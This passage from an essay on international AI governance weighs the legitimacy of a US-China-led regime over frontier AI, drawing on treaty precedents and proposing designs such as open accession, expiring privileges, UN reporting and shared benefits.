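Buchanan and Keohane's exception for desperate situations gives this argument some support, but it excuses a fault only if the institution can and will correct that fault. An emergency council with a binding date for sharing power might qualify, but one that could keep all its privileges forever would not, however great the danger.

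Defenders can also point out that few countries are able to act. Abecassis and colleagues argue, however, that other states could pool enough computing power to build frontier models within a few years, although keeping up would probably require far more investment. Even then, these states could not stop the United States or China from building dangerous systems. Any effective regime must therefore include both countries, but this does not entitle them to run it alone.

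Another argument is that no country has a right to expose everyone else to a serious risk of extinction, so others may stop it without its consent. At present this argument applies mainly to the United States and China themselves. It gives them little authority over a country that only runs existing models for its schools and hospitals.

Finally, small groups have sometimes made rules that many other countries later accepted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known case. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and nearly 60 now belong to it. A newer member can gain a vote by doing substantial scientific research in Antarctica. Malaysia criticized the treaty as an exclusive club at the UN in the 1980s, but joined it in 2011.

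The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also began with a limited group in 1987. It restricted its members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every UN member eventually joined.

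These cases support starting small, but their success depended partly on giving newcomers votes or money. They were also easier than AI would be, because few countries had much to gain in Antarctica and industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

### Designs that would make the regime more acceptable

The simplest improvement would be to apply strict rules only to the United States and China at first. If the two countries later wanted to bind others, they could borrow from these earlier agreements.

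| Design | Which objection it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Open accession with votes | Lack of a voice, and partly the two judging themselves | The original members may set entry terms that few can meet |
| End date for the two powers' privileges | Permanent privilege | Either power may leave when its privileges end |
| Narrow mandate | Control over citizens | Governments may ignore the limits at home |
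| Reports to the UN | Lack of a voice, and the two judging themselves | Other countries can criticise decisions but not reverse them |
| Independent scientific review | The two judging themselves, and limits that outlast the danger | Reviewers need access to secret information |
| Shared benefits | The unequal costs to countries without a voice | Aid and access to models do not replace a vote |

Any country that joins later should get a vote as well as duties. The Antarctic Treaty gives later members a vote only if they do substantial research in Antarctica. A similar test for AI, based on the size of a national research programme, would favour rich countries. A fairer council could reserve some seats for countries that make chips or host large data centres, and let each region elect members to the rest. Its voting rule could follow the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten limits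 on ozone-depleting chemicals only with majorities of both developed and developing countries.

End dates carry some risk. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any member end the agreement from the close of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. An AI treaty would be safer if only the two powers' special voting rights expired and a wider council took over automatically, because the new members would not need the two powers' permission.

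A narrow mandate could cover only large training runs and the chips needed for them, and forbid governments from using inspection data for ordinary policing. MIRI's draft includes a few such limits. For example, it caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each member country, but the Council could change that number. Any expansion of the mandate should instead require the approval of the countries it would affect.

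Regular reports to the UN General Assembly would let other governments compare the regime's conduct with its promises. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify important decisions publicly and give critics a chance to respond in time. They argue that outsiders can reasonably suspect a fault in an institution that withholds information, just as a buyer can when a used-car seller refuses to let a mechanic inspect the car. A secret exemption for American and Chinese military systems would justify the same suspicion.

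The UN's scientific panel could help with the review. According to Tanner and colleagues, it has 40 members from all five UN regions and published its first report this year. Its leaders declined to recommend policies because they did not want to politicise its evidence. The panel could therefore assess whether a limit still matched the danger and leave the decision to the council. But its mandate lasts only three years, and critics have already questioned its independence. It would also need inspection data, which neither power has offered to share.

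The benefits shared with other countries could include monitored computing power, access to useful models and help with security. A fund with guaranteed contributions would be better than favours that the United States or China could withdraw from a government that criticised them.

Placing important AI infrastructure in third countries would do more to restrain the two powers. Scher and colleagues suggest this option but leave it out of the draft. Host countries could punish the United States or China for leaving the treaty by seizing or destroying that country's infrastructure. Both powers would probably resist, and a host might abuse its position, but few other designs would give other countries real leverage.

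The objection about authoritarian government is the hardest to answer. Outside review can expose abuse, and a narrow mandate can limit the excuses for it, but neither lets Chinese citizens remove their leaders or guarantees that American officials obey their own courts. This is a reason for the joint system to collect as little information about individuals as possible, even if that means detecting some violations later.
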